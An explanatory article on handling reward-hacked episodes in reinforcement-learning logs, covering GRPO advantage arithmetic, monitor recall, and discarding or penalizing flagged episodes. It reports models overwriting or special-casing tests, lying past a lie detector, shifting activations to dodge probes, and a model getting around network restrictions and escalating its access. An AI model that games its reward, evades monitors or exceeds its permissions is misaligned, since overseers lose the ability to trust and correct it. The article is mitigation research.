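# Repairing a model when only some of its reward-hacked training episodes have been found

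## Reward-hacked episodes and what an audit of the logs finds

In reinforcement learning, a language model that has already learned to produce text attempts tasks and receives a score, called the reward, for each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score comes from a program or another model, and either can have flaws. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting such a flaw instead of doing the task as intended. Developers look for reward hacking in their training logs and usually find only some of it. They then have to decide what to do about the attempts they found, knowing that the ones they missed have also shaped the model.

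An episode is one attempt at one task, from prompt to final reward (many papers call it a "rollout" or "trajectory"). An environment is a task or family of tasks, together with the code or model that scores the attempts.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a coding environment from medium and hard LeetCode programming exercises. A response earned 3 points for passing the problem's unit tests, which are short checks of what the code does, and half a point for code that compiled. The flaw was that a response could define its own run_tests() function and bypass the real checks, so a useless solution could pass. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, did not do this before training and was not prompted to. Yet in all ten runs without a monitor, hacked responses came to outnumber correct ones within 400 training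 steps.

An exploit is one way of reward hacking, and an environment can allow several. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Countdown, a game of combining given integers to reach a target number. The model had to return both a solution function and the test function that checks it, and it earned full reward if the solution passed the returned test. It could hack the reward by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check that limits each integer to one use, or swapping in an easier problem and solving that.

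### How a score changes the weights

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the company DeepSeek on a language model for mathematics, introduced a widely used training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The training program takes a prompt, samples a group of episodes from the current model, scores them and compares the scores within the group. It then updates the weights and samples again from the updated model. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each question. Wong and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 16 prompts at every step, which comes to 256 episodes a step and 102,400 over a run of 400 steps.

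The comparison within the group yields the advantage, a measure of how much better an episode scored than the others on the same prompt:

A = (r − mean) / sd

Here r is the episode's reward, and the mean and standard deviation (sd) are those of the rewards in its group. The update makes an episode more likely if its advantage A is positive and less likely if A is negative, and the size of A determines how strongly. Real implementations also limit the size of each update and add a term that keeps the model close to a reference copy. Rewards are often 1 or 0, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), where a verifier checks the final answer.

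Take one group of eight episodes on the same coding prompt. Two of them replace the tests, and a monitor flags both. A third also replaces the tests, and the monitor misses it. A fourth solves the problem honestly. These four score 1, and the remaining four fail and score 0. The mean is 4/8 = 0.5, and since every reward lies exactly 0.5 away from it, the standard deviation is 0.5 as well. Each episode that scored 1 therefore has

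A = (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1

and each failure has −1. The unflagged hack and the honest solution get the same push. As long as nobody acts on the two flags, the flagged hacks get it too, so three quarters of the positive reinforcement on this prompt goes to hacking. (The figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version gives about +0.94, again the same for all four.)

How strongly an episode pushes the model depends on the scores of the other episodes for the same prompt. Suppose the problem is too hard for the model, so seven of the eight episodes score 0 and one hack scores 1. The mean is then 0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the hack gets an advantage of about +2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions on which nearly all answers are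 right or nearly all are wrong. If all eight episodes score 1, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no push, however many of the eight are hacks.

### What the log holds and what a monitor does

A training log typically holds the prompt, the model's full output, the reward and the training step for each episode. If the model uses tools, the log also holds the commands and their results. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at points during training, are stored with the log. Hacked and honest successes get the same reward, so a person or an automated system has to read the episodes to find the hacks.

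A monitor is a program, classifier or language model that reads the logged episodes and flags those that appear to be reward-hacked. Wong and colleagues used two kinds. One was a language model that graded each response from 0 to 10 for signs of hacking. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations and outputs a score between 0 and 1. With either kind, the developer has to choose the score above which an episode is flagged.

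A monitor's performance at a given threshold is described by its recall and its false positive rate. Recall is the share of all reward-hacked episodes that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest episodes that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both, but how much recall improves for a given increase in false positives varies widely. *hacktrace* (2026), a paper on detecting reward hacking in code, reports the recall of a prompted Qwen3-8B model at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. In one set of results, recall rose from 0.4% to 6.2% to 29.2%. In another, it was already 94.6% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so lowering the threshold further could add little.

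Recall also depends on which exploits the model uses. In the Countdown experiment, Ward and colleagues deliberately limited the monitor so that it caught every always-passing test and no other hack. Before reinforcement learning, the model hacked in 4.7% of episodes, and always-passing tests made up 2.0 of those percentage points, so the monitor's recall was about 43%. After training without any intervention, the model wrote always-passing tests in most episodes, which would have raised the same monitor's recall. Recall measured early in a run therefore need not hold later.

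Residue is the set of reward-hacked episodes that an audit fails to detect. An unflagged episode may therefore still be reward-hacked, a point that Ward and colleagues build into their definition of a monitor.

Anthropic ran an audit of this kind on a large model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's April 2026 system card, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training run. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarized them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behavior, and several researchers reviewed the summaries and related transcripts. They found Mythos Preview getting around network restrictions to download data that shortened its task. Attempts appeared in about 0.05% of episodes and successes in about 0.01%. The automated tool flagged a broader pattern, in which the model escalated its access within its execution environment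 after being blocked, in about 0.2% of episodes. These rates are estimates, because the tool could have missed cases or raised false alarms.

The number of cases such a tool misses is harder to establish. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports a test of a key component of the company's training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks. The monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to have rated them a severe issue. This is a looser standard than recall over episodes, because a hack can cross the alarm threshold even when many of its episodes go unflagged. Anthropic also checks environments for flaws before training starts. It fixed many problems that way but still trained on some flawed environments it had not caught in time.

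### An audit of a million episodes

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a training run produced 1,000,000 episodes, 2% of which are hacks, and a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate checks all of them. An episode counts as "honest" if it contains no hack, even if it fails the task.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Honest | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
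| Total | 27,800 | 972,200 | 1,000,000 |

The developer sees only the bottom row, which shows 27,800 flagged episodes and 972,200 unflagged ones. The flagged episodes include 9,800 honest ones, a little over a third, and the unflagged episodes include 2,000 hacks, roughly one in 486. These missed hacks are the residue, and nothing in the log distinguishes them from the honest unflagged episodes.

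Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends heavily on how common hacks are. If only 0.2% of the million episodes were hacks, the same monitor would flag 11,780 episodes, of which only 1,800, about 15%, would be hacks. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) reports the opposite case, with a monitor that read prompts instead of episodes. In one setting, 85% of its flags were correct even though it flagged 30 of the 56 prompts that rarely led to hacking. Nearly every prompt in that setting described the hack, so few could be flagged wrongly. Precision measured on one run is therefore a poor guide to precision on another run with a different rate of hacking.

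Human reviewers have to check thousands of false alarms, and they make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers in some cases dismissed flagged environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Those flags were for whole environments, but reviewers can make the same mistake with single episodes. If reviewers in the million-episode audit wrongly cleared a tenth of the 18,000 correctly flagged hacks, the number of missed hacks would rise from 2,000 to 3,800.

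### Before and after the update

Finding a hacked episode does not undo it. In simplified form, one training step is

new weights = old weights + η × (A₁g₁ + A₂g₂ + … + Aₙgₙ)

where gᵢ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make episode i more likely, Aᵢ is that episode's advantage, and η is a small step size. If a monitor flags episode 3 before this step, the developer can still change A₃ or strike out the whole term. After the step, the term is part of the weights. The log entry only records that it happened, and deleting the entry changes nothing in the model.

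Subtracting the term later does not work either, except as a rough approximation, because the altered model produced the next batch of episodes and the training program computed their updates from the altered weights. If the hack earned a positive advantage, similar hacks became somewhat more likely in that batch, where they could score 1 and earn a positive advantage again. An exploit that enters at step 100 of a 400-step run can spread this way for 300 steps, and even the honest episodes from those steps come from a slightly different model. These differences accumulate. *DeepSeekMath* similarly observes that in ordinary training, samples from the model being trained differ little from those of the starting model at first, and much more later on. How fast a trait spreads, and under what pressure, is still an open research question. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December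 2026 by Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a formal framework for measuring this.

The timing of a flag therefore matters a good deal. Wong and colleagues ran their monitors inside the training loop, where a flag could lower an episode's reward or drop the episode before the update. According to its April account, Anthropic does not train directly against its reinforcement learning monitors. When they detect a reward hack, the company finds and fixes the flaw in the environment, which suggests that the flagged episodes have usually trained the model already. Detection can come even later, as with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to reward hack Anthropic did not detect until late in training. The delay matters beyond the exploit itself because reward hacking can generalize to worse behavior.

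Developers have several remedies to choose from:

- Discarding removes the flagged episodes from the training data, so that they contribute nothing to the update.
- Relabeling keeps the flagged episodes and replaces their reward, for instance with zero or a penalty.
- Inoculation prompting trains the model under an instruction that permits or requests the hack, and leaves the instruction out at deployment.
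- Rolling back restores a checkpoint from before the model learned the exploit and trains again from there, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with three days of training on Mythos Preview.
- Removal from the weights tries to take the exploit out of the model itself. In gradient routing, the method that Ward and colleagues use, flagged episodes update only a set of added parameters, which the developer later deletes. Corrective unlearning starts from a model that has already trained on corrupted data and tries to remove the effect when only part of that data is known.

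Discarding, relabeling and gradient routing all require a hacked episode to be flagged before the model is updated on it. If a developer finds the hack afterwards, they can still discard or relabel the episode in the log, but the model changes only if it is then trained on the corrected data. Inoculation prompting doesn't require flagging individual episodes, but the instruction has to be in place during training. Developers can still roll back the model or use corrective unlearning after the weights have been updated.

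## Discarding the episodes that were found

The simplest way to handle a flagged episode is to leave it out of training. This takes little extra work or compute, because the monitor has already run and the developer doesn't have to sample new episodes or decide what reward the flagged one should have had. Penalizing flagged episodes requires choosing the size of the penalty, and it trains the model away from honest work whenever the monitor flags an honest episode by mistake. Discarding that episode only removes one training example.

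Discarding also gives the model little information about the monitor. A penalty pushes the model away from whatever the monitor reacts to, which may be the hack itself or a surface feature that the model can change while still hacking. A dropped episode doesn't push the model in any direction. Wong and colleagues, who call this intervention screening, checked whether a model trained under a probe shifted its internal activations in a way that lowered the probe's score. They saw this shift in many runs with penalties, but not when they dropped the flagged episodes. But the model still learned to hack, using responses that the probe would have misjudged from the start. With a language model as the monitor, they saw no benefit from screening.

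### The group of eight after discarding

In the group of eight from the previous section, two flagged hacks, one missed hack and one honest solution scored 1, and four failures scored 0. Suppose the developer drops the two flagged hacks before the update and computes the advantages from the remaining six episodes, as Wong and colleagues did. The mean is now 2/6 ≈ 0.33 and the standard deviation is about 0.47, so each remaining success has

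A = (1 − 0.33) / 0.47 ≈ +1.41

| Episodes | Number | Advantage, all eight kept | Advantage, two dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged hacks | 2 | +1 | no push |
| Missed hack | 1 | +1 | +1.41 |
| Honest solution | 1 | +1 | +1.41 |
| Failures | 4 | −1 | −0.71 |

The missed hack gets a 41% stronger push than if the developer had done nothing. Discarding still helps on this prompt, because the total push toward hacking falls from 3 to 1.41 and the honest solution's share of the positive push rises from a quarter to a half.

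The same thing happens in any group with rewards of 1 and 0. If S episodes succeed and F episodes fail, the advantage of a success simplifies to

A = √(F / S)

Dropping flagged hacks lowers the number of successes in a group (S) but not the number of failures (F), so the advantage of every remaining success rises. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive this relation for the sample standard deviation in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, and note that a missed hack is reinforced most strongly when few other episodes in the group pass.

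Hard problems are therefore the worst case. In a group of 16 with ten hacks, six failures and no honest solution, each hack has an advantage of about +0.77, or 7.7 in total. If the monitor catches nine of the hacks and the developer drops them, the last one gets √6 ≈ +2.45, so about a third of the push toward hacking remains. The push disappears only if the monitor catches all ten, because the remaining episodes are then all failures with equal scores. False alarms can make things worse. If the monitor had also flagged the honest solution in the group of eight, the missed hack would have been the only success left, with an advantage of +2.

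Discarding narrows the gap between hacking and honest work on the same prompt, but the update still favors hacking. If the four failures in the group of eight count as honest attempts and each dropped hack counts as zero, the three hacks have an average advantage of +0.47 and the five honest attempts average −0.28. Without discarding, the averages would have been +1 and −0.6, so the gap shrinks by about half. The update favors hacking whenever a missed hack gets a positive advantage, because the advantages of the kept episodes always add up to zero and the honest attempts must together get a negative one. Discarding can therefore slow the spread of an exploit on such a prompt, but it can't reverse it. Any push against the exploit has to come from elsewhere, such as the term that keeps the model close to a reference copy.

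A developer can avoid strengthening the residue by computing the advantages over all eight episodes before removing the two flagged terms. The missed hack's advantage then stays at +1. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. In those versions, discarding the flagged episodes first still raises the missed hack's advantage, but by less, from 0.5 to 0.67.

### When the monitor catches every hack

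Discarding can fail even when the monitor misses nothing, contrary to what the above suggests. Wong and colleagues screened episodes with ground-truth labels from the coding environment, so that no reward-hacked episode contributed to the policy update, and hacking still broke out in four of ten runs. They call the result surprising, and *Steering RL Training*, an earlier benchmark of such interventions, had reported that ground-truth monitors successfully mitigated hacking.

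The explanation is that an episode counted as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and did not also contain a correct solution. Episodes stayed in training if the model wrote its own test function but still failed to get the reward, or if it wrote one alongside a correct solution and earned full reward. In a run that Wong and colleagues examined, these two kinds came to make up most of the episodes that survived screening. The correct ones reinforced the habit of overwriting tests. Once a model has that habit, it hacks whenever it can't solve the problem, and because the developer drops those episodes instead of penalizing them, nothing in training discourages the hacking.

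An audit's definition of a hack therefore matters as much as its recall. A monitor that checks whether the reward was undeserved will pass an episode in which the model tampered with the tests but also solved the problem. Wong and colleagues recommend setting a low screening threshold, which flags many honest episodes too, so that most attempted hacks are discarded along with the successful ones.

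In a second environment, a model answered patients' medical questions, each of which ended with a leading suggestion. Half of the suggestions were wrong. The model got full reward for matching a physician's answer and half the reward for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. At the chosen threshold, the probe had a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 48% on test data. Screening with this probe, combined with easier questions, reduced the hacking rate to that of a model trained without the loophole, but the model gave slightly fewer correct answers.

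A third environment rewarded detail in short biographies so heavily that the model learned to invent facts. The same approach reduced hacking only slightly there. The probe detected 68% of the hacks in test data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

### Filtering a log for later use

Developers also discard episodes after a run has ended, sometimes because they want to use the log for supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate the recorded outputs. Supervised training usually has no advantages or groups. The developer keeps the successful episodes, and each one counts about equally, so dropping some hacks doesn't strengthen the ones that remain. The log is also fixed, so a missed exploit can't spread from one batch to the next.

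If 30% of the honest episodes in the million-episode audit succeeded, the 20,000 hacks would make up about 6.4% of the successful episodes without filtering. After the developer removes everything flagged, the 2,000 missed hacks would make up about 0.7%. Filtering is therefore a large improvement for little effort, provided the developer trains a model that hasn't already learned the exploit.

The remaining 99.3% of episodes may be less harmless than they look, because a model inclined to hack wrote them too. The most direct test of this is *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a LessWrong post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025). They removed every hack from a dataset, trained a model on the rest, and found that it hacked more.

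### A dataset with no hacks in it

Each prompt asked for a short program and included test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by treating that test's input as a special case, which counted as a hack. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, it hacked 28% of the time, according to a language model acting as judge.

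They then cleaned the data by sampling ten completions for each problem and keeping one at random from those that the judge considered honest. If all ten were hacks, they dropped the problem. This left only 146 examples, few enough to check by hand. In that check, they found and removed two or three special-cased solutions that the judge had missed.

Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the instruction deleted from the prompts, so that each example paired a neutral request with an honest answer. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than the baseline. A control model trained on the same answers with the instruction left in place hacked less than before, so the increase depended on the changed prompt. The researchers call this procedure re-contextualization, and it is roughly the reverse of inoculation prompting.

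*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports that re-contextualized training on honest answers produced nearly as much hacking as standard training on only hacks. One commenter objected that this comparison is misleading. The standard training kept the instruction in the prompt, so that model may have learned to special-case when told to, rather than unasked.

The researchers considered two explanations. The first is that the model answered honestly but still focused on the tests in its reasoning beforehand. In one example, it considered using a conditional structure to get around the tests' incorrect expected results, then wrote the correct program. Training on such text teaches the model to think about passing tests when nobody has mentioned it, which may also lead it to act on that goal more often.

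The second explanation is subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that doesn't visibly express it. In the standard experiment, a "teacher" model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers. Researchers filter out any reference to cats, then fine-tune a "student" on the numbers, starting from the same underlying model. The student sometimes comes to favor cats too. The cause is still under study. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to the student learning a steering vector, a shift in internal activations that produces the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) ties it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) also found the effect in paraphrased sentences despite aggressive content filtering, although only two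 of five traits transferred strongly and the only model tested was GPT-4.1 nano.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers, since subliminal learning should mostly fail between different models. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. In every model, hacking was higher after re-contextualized training than after standard training on the same answers. The visible reasoning therefore probably accounts for part of the effect, and subliminal learning may add to it in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

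One reader of the post asked whether all the reasoning looked as suspicious as the published examples, which would make the result less surprising. The researchers sampled ten completions and judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. They then had a language model grade the whole dataset, and it labeled 50% of the reasoning traces as mentioning a test case, 32% as stating an intention to pass the tests, and 20% as identifying a test as wrong.

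The same reader suggested that filtering might have removed the problems where models naturally hack. On the remaining problems, talking about hacking would be about as close as a model could come to hacking, and training would reinforce it. The researchers replied that they had drawn ten samples per problem, so they could often find an honest answer even where hacking was common. This weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it, because filtering still removed problems where all ten samples were hacks.

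Another commenter suspected that the judge had missed some hacks. Besides the check by hand, the researchers had evidence from an earlier version of the experiment, which needed no judge because the model chose between an honest program and a special-cased one. They had seen the effect there too.

Several readers asked for a version trained on the programs alone, without the reasoning. This would show whether removing the reasoning from a log is enough to make it safe. The researchers agreed it would be very informative, but the post doesn't include it.

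How much this matters for a filtered training log depends on the prompts. The danger is greatest when a developer collects episodes under instructions that stress passing the tests, filters them by outcome, and trains on them with plainer prompts. A developer who keeps the prompts unchanged is closer to the control, in which hacking fell. The experiment doesn't settle what happens when the log comes from a run in which the model learned to hack. The focus on tests then comes from the weights rather than an instruction, so it may show up in the reasoning under any prompt. The researchers think re-contextualization is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today. They are concerned more generally that any training that makes a model reason more about hacking might increase hacking, however well the developer detects the hacks.

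### Filtering by forecast effect

So far, a monitor has decided which episodes to drop by looking at the episodes themselves. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) proposes deciding by how the data would change the learner. This method needs no description of a hack, so it could help with exploits that a monitor doesn't recognize.

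It works with agents that store their experience in a replay buffer and keep learning from it. Each entry is a transition: a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. The agent also has a reward model, which predicts the reward of an action, and a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow. When a new transition arrives, the program does the following:

1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one on the buffer alone and the other on the buffer plus the new transition.
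2. It lets both copies act from the same starting situations.
3. It scores their behavior with the original agent's reward model and value function, which it holds fixed.
4. It admits the transition if the copy trained with it scores at least as high as the other copy. Otherwise it discards the transition.

The score of a course of action over n steps is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ

where the r's are the predicted rewards, Q is the estimated value of what comes after, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. If this score is never off by more than ε from the true return, admitting a transition can make the forecast behavior worse by at most 2ε.

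In one test environment, an agent should push a box upward, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious reward of +5. An ordinary agent learns to keep returning to that cell, which moves the box down. The new method rejects the +5 transition because a copy of the agent trained on it neglects the box, and the current reward model has learned to reward only moving the box up. In a variant where collecting the +5 doesn't interfere with pushing the box up, the method accepts every transition. A cruder rule that discards any transition with a surprising reward also throws out useful data and doesn't reach the best performance.

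Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four such gridworlds (small worlds made of cells) and three simulated robots with faulty rewards. In all seven, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents hacked the reward. Discarding rejected transitions also worked better than punishing them, but this finding is specific to the method, because punishment keeps the copies from learning the bad behavior during the forecast, so the program can't detect it.

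The method mainly requires a starting dataset without any hacks. Without pretraining on such data, it did no better than the ordinary agent. Much of the protection may come from the clean data itself. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the forecasts and froze the reward model after pretraining, the agent still matched the true-reward agent in five of the seven tasks. The forecasts mattered in the other two, where the frozen model contained errors. If the reward model already assigns high reward to a hack, the method will let it through.

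These results come from a very different setting from training a language model with GRPO, which has no value function and learns from fresh episodes instead of a buffer. The extra computation is another obstacle. The method made training the simulated robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower, even though it checked only transitions with surprising rewards. In a 400-step run like that of Wong and colleagues, checking every episode with two ten-step forecasts would take about two million extra training steps. A developer could instead forecast the effect of a whole environment, which would need far fewer checks, but the experiments didn't test that. The clean starting data might be easier to find, since some models don't hack at the beginning of a run.

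### When discarding is enough

Discarding episodes during a run is most likely to work on problems that the model can often solve honestly. Suppose that, of eight episodes, five are honest solutions, one is a failure, and two are hacks, one of which the monitor catches. Discarding the caught hack raises the other hack's advantage only from 0.38 to 0.41, and the honest solutions receive five sixths of the total positive advantage. Easier problems also make hacking less likely. When Wong and colleagues replaced part of their coding problems with easier ones, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%.

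The monitor has to flag attempted hacks as well as successful ones, and its recall has to stay high on new hacks that emerge during training. The biography probe failed this second requirement. If the monitor misses one exploit entirely, discarding the flagged episodes leaves that exploit with its full reward and removes the exploits competing with it. Ward and colleagues built their experiments around hacks of this kind and used filtering as one of the baselines.

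A developer can tolerate more missed hacks in a log that will be used as supervised training data, because their number doesn't grow while the log is in use. In that case, it is safer to keep each episode with the prompt that produced it, and to check how the model reasoned about the tests as well as whether its final answer is honest.

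## Relabeling the reward of the episodes that were found

Unlike discarding, relabeling trains the model against the exploit. The flagged episode stays in training with a reward of zero or a penalty, so that the update makes similar hacks less likely.

### The group of eight after a penalty

Suppose the developer rescores the two flagged hacks in the group of eight from 1 to −1 and leaves the other rewards as they were. The mean is then 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so each flagged hack has

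A = (−1 − 0) / 0.71 ≈ −1.41

and the missed hack has +1.41.

| Episodes | Number | All kept | Flagged hacks dropped | Flagged hacks rescored at 0 | Flagged hacks rescored at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged hacks | 2 | +1 | no push | −0.58 | −1.41 |
| Missed hack | 1 | +1 | +1.41 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Honest solution | 1 | +1 | +1.41 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Failures | 4 | −1 | −0.71 | −0.58 | 0 |
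| Average of the three hacks | | +1 | +0.47 | +0.19 | −0.47 |
| Average of the five honest attempts | | −0.6 | −0.28 | −0.12 | +0.28 |

The missed hack gets the same +1.41 under the penalty as after discarding. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty scorers, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including wrong answers. But the penalty now pushes against the flagged hacks strongly enough to outweigh the missed one. On this prompt, a penalty can therefore reverse the spread of the exploit, while discarding could only slow it.

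That conclusion depends on treating all three hacks as one behavior. If the missed hack uses a different exploit, lowering the probability of the flagged hacks may barely affect it, leaving almost nothing to offset its +1.41.

Rescoring the found hacks at zero isn't enough here. The hacks still average a higher reward than the honest attempts, and the missed hack gets its strongest reinforcement because only two of the eight episodes now count as successes.

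False alarms do more harm with relabeling than with discarding. If the monitor had also flagged the honest solution and the developer had rescored it at −1, that solution would get −1.13, each failure +0.38, and the missed hack +1.89. The update would favor failing over solving the problem.

### When hacking still pays

Suppose a hack earns R, the developer subtracts a penalty p from every flagged episode, and the monitor has recall r. On average a hack then earns R − rp. If an honest attempt earns V on average, hacking pays as long as R − rp is greater than V. The break-even recall is therefore

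r* = (R − V) / p

In the group of eight, R is 1 and V is 1/5, because one of the five honest attempts succeeded. Rescoring a hack from 1 to −1 makes p = 2, which gives a break-even recall of 0.4. Rescoring it to 0 makes p = 1, which gives a break-even recall of 0.8. The monitor caught two of the three hacks, a recall of 0.67, so rescoring to −1 was enough but rescoring to 0 wasn't.

V also depends on the monitor, since it flags some honest attempts by mistake. If honest attempts succeed with probability s, earn R when they do, and draw a mistaken penalty with probability f, then V = sR − fp. Hacking stops paying when

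r − f > (1 − s) × R / p

If the penalty equals the reward, the monitor's recall minus its false positive rate must exceed the share of honest attempts that fail. A weak model on hard problems therefore needs a much better monitor than a strong model on easy ones.

In their coding environment, Wong and colleagues set the penalty at 3, equal to the reward for passing the tests, and code that compiled still earned half a point. They simulated a monitor with 90% accuracy by flipping a random tenth of the true labels, so its recall was 0.9 and its false positive rate was 0.1. The model solved about 35% of problems around the time hacking usually began.

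Hack: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

Honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work receives more reward than hacking on average here, because the gap between recall and false positive rate is 0.8, above the required 0.65. If label errors are random flips, a gap of 0.65 corresponds to a label accuracy of 82.5%, at which honest work and hacking receive equal reward on average.

However, GRPO compares episodes on the same prompt, so an average over all problems can hide that hacks are still reinforced on the hardest ones. On a problem the model never solves, an honest attempt earns 0.5, or 0.2 on average after mistaken penalties. A hack still earns 0.8 under the same 90% monitor, so it gets a positive advantage.

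This seems to have happened in the study's forerunner, a blog post the same researchers published in December 2025. It used only the coding environment, with three 200-step runs per setup. One of the three runs with a 90%-accurate monitor and a penalty ended in hacking. By about step 100, hacks made up roughly 20% of responses and earned 0.8 on average, while most wrong answers earned 0.5. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.1, but it would also have punished falsely flagged responses more. A conference version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added the medical environment.

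### Random errors and real monitors

The full study, from November 2026, added the biography environment and ran each setup with ten random seeds. The model answered without written reasoning throughout. Wong and colleagues first tried the most obvious penalty, subtracting 3 points whenever a probe or a language model judge flagged a coding response. They had trained the probe on unrelated examples of deception and sycophancy. The judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model, with a general description of reward hacking in its prompt.

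Most runs still ended in hacking. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, models trained with the probe solved slightly fewer, and both did far worse than a model trained without the loophole.

The break-even formula explains part of this. The table shows its results for the recall and false positive rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training, assuming a solve rate of 35% and a penalty of 3.

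| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Average reward of a hack | Average reward of an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Probe, lower threshold | 88% | 40% | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Judge, Qwen3 235B | 67% | 4% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Judge, GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4% | 1.49 | 1.42 |

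Under the probe, hacking earned more reward than honest responses from the start, while under the judge it earned about the same. The probe's low recall is therefore enough to explain its failure. Lowering its threshold raises recall to 88%, but the probe then also penalizes 40% of honest responses, so by this estimate hacking still earns more.

The formula can't explain why the simulated monitors did so well. At 70% accuracy, hacking should be far more rewarding than under the judge. Yet the simulated monitors, at both 70% and 90% accuracy, suppressed hacking and improved performance at least as well as the real monitors, including those of equal or higher accuracy. Matching the real monitors is a low bar, since the model still hacked in most runs that used them. The simulated monitors probably did well because their errors are random, so the model can't learn anything from them. A real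 monitor misses some kinds of hack more than others, and its recall falls as training shifts the model toward the kinds it misses most.

A model that a monitor penalizes can learn hacks that the monitor doesn't flag. In the penalty baseline of Ward and colleagues, the flagged hack disappeared, but an unflagged one spread to about 26% of episodes whatever the size of the penalty. The relevant recall is the recall on that particular exploit, and if it is zero, rp is zero however large the penalty is.

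Other work also suggests that average error rates are a poor guide to how training will turn out when the errors are systematic. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that, with noisy scorers, the outcome depends on the scorer's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. If the difference is positive, noise mostly slows learning, but if it is zero or negative, more training fails to improve the model or makes it worse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), however, tested hand-designed systematic errors on a simple task and found that some delayed learning, while others stopped it early or made it collapse. Neither the overall error rate nor the difference used in *Rate or Fate?* was a good predictor of which would happen.

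*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) provides an independent check of the break-even recall. In its experiment, a lie detector that reads a model's activations labeled the responses. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector's recall is r, a lie earns 2 − 3r on average, which equals the reward for a true answer when r is 1/3. Changing the detector's threshold could vary its recall from about 35% to 99.8%, so honesty should have earned more reward than lying at practically every setting. Yet some models trained with GRPO lied more than 85% of the time.

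Models became honest when the recall was high enough, or when a strong penalty kept them close to an honest reference model. The break-even recall is best treated as a minimum. A monitor with lower recall will probably fail, and one with higher recall may also fail if its recall drops during training.

### How large a penalty and how high a recall

Wong and colleagues tested penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6 points, against a reward of 3 points for a correct solution, and varied the monitors' thresholds. Small penalties and low-recall monitors didn't reduce hacking at all. The model learned the hack and was occasionally penalized, without first learning to get around the monitor. This fits the formula, since with a 1.5-point penalty a hack is worth 2.0 points and an honest attempt 1.55, even if the monitor never makes a mistake.

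Larger penalties and higher recall suppressed hacking better. To capture both in one measure, Wong and colleagues divided the average penalty in the first 20 steps by the rest of the reward. The higher this ratio, the less hacking they saw, with a correlation of −0.65.

Setting the ratio too high caused other damage. In one variant, every response received a penalty in proportion to the probe's score, even if the score was low. At double weight, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers. The average penalty was close to the reward for a correct solution, so the model learned mostly about the probe and little about programming. In groups where most responses had a negative reward, a useless response that the probe happened not to flag scored higher than most of the others.

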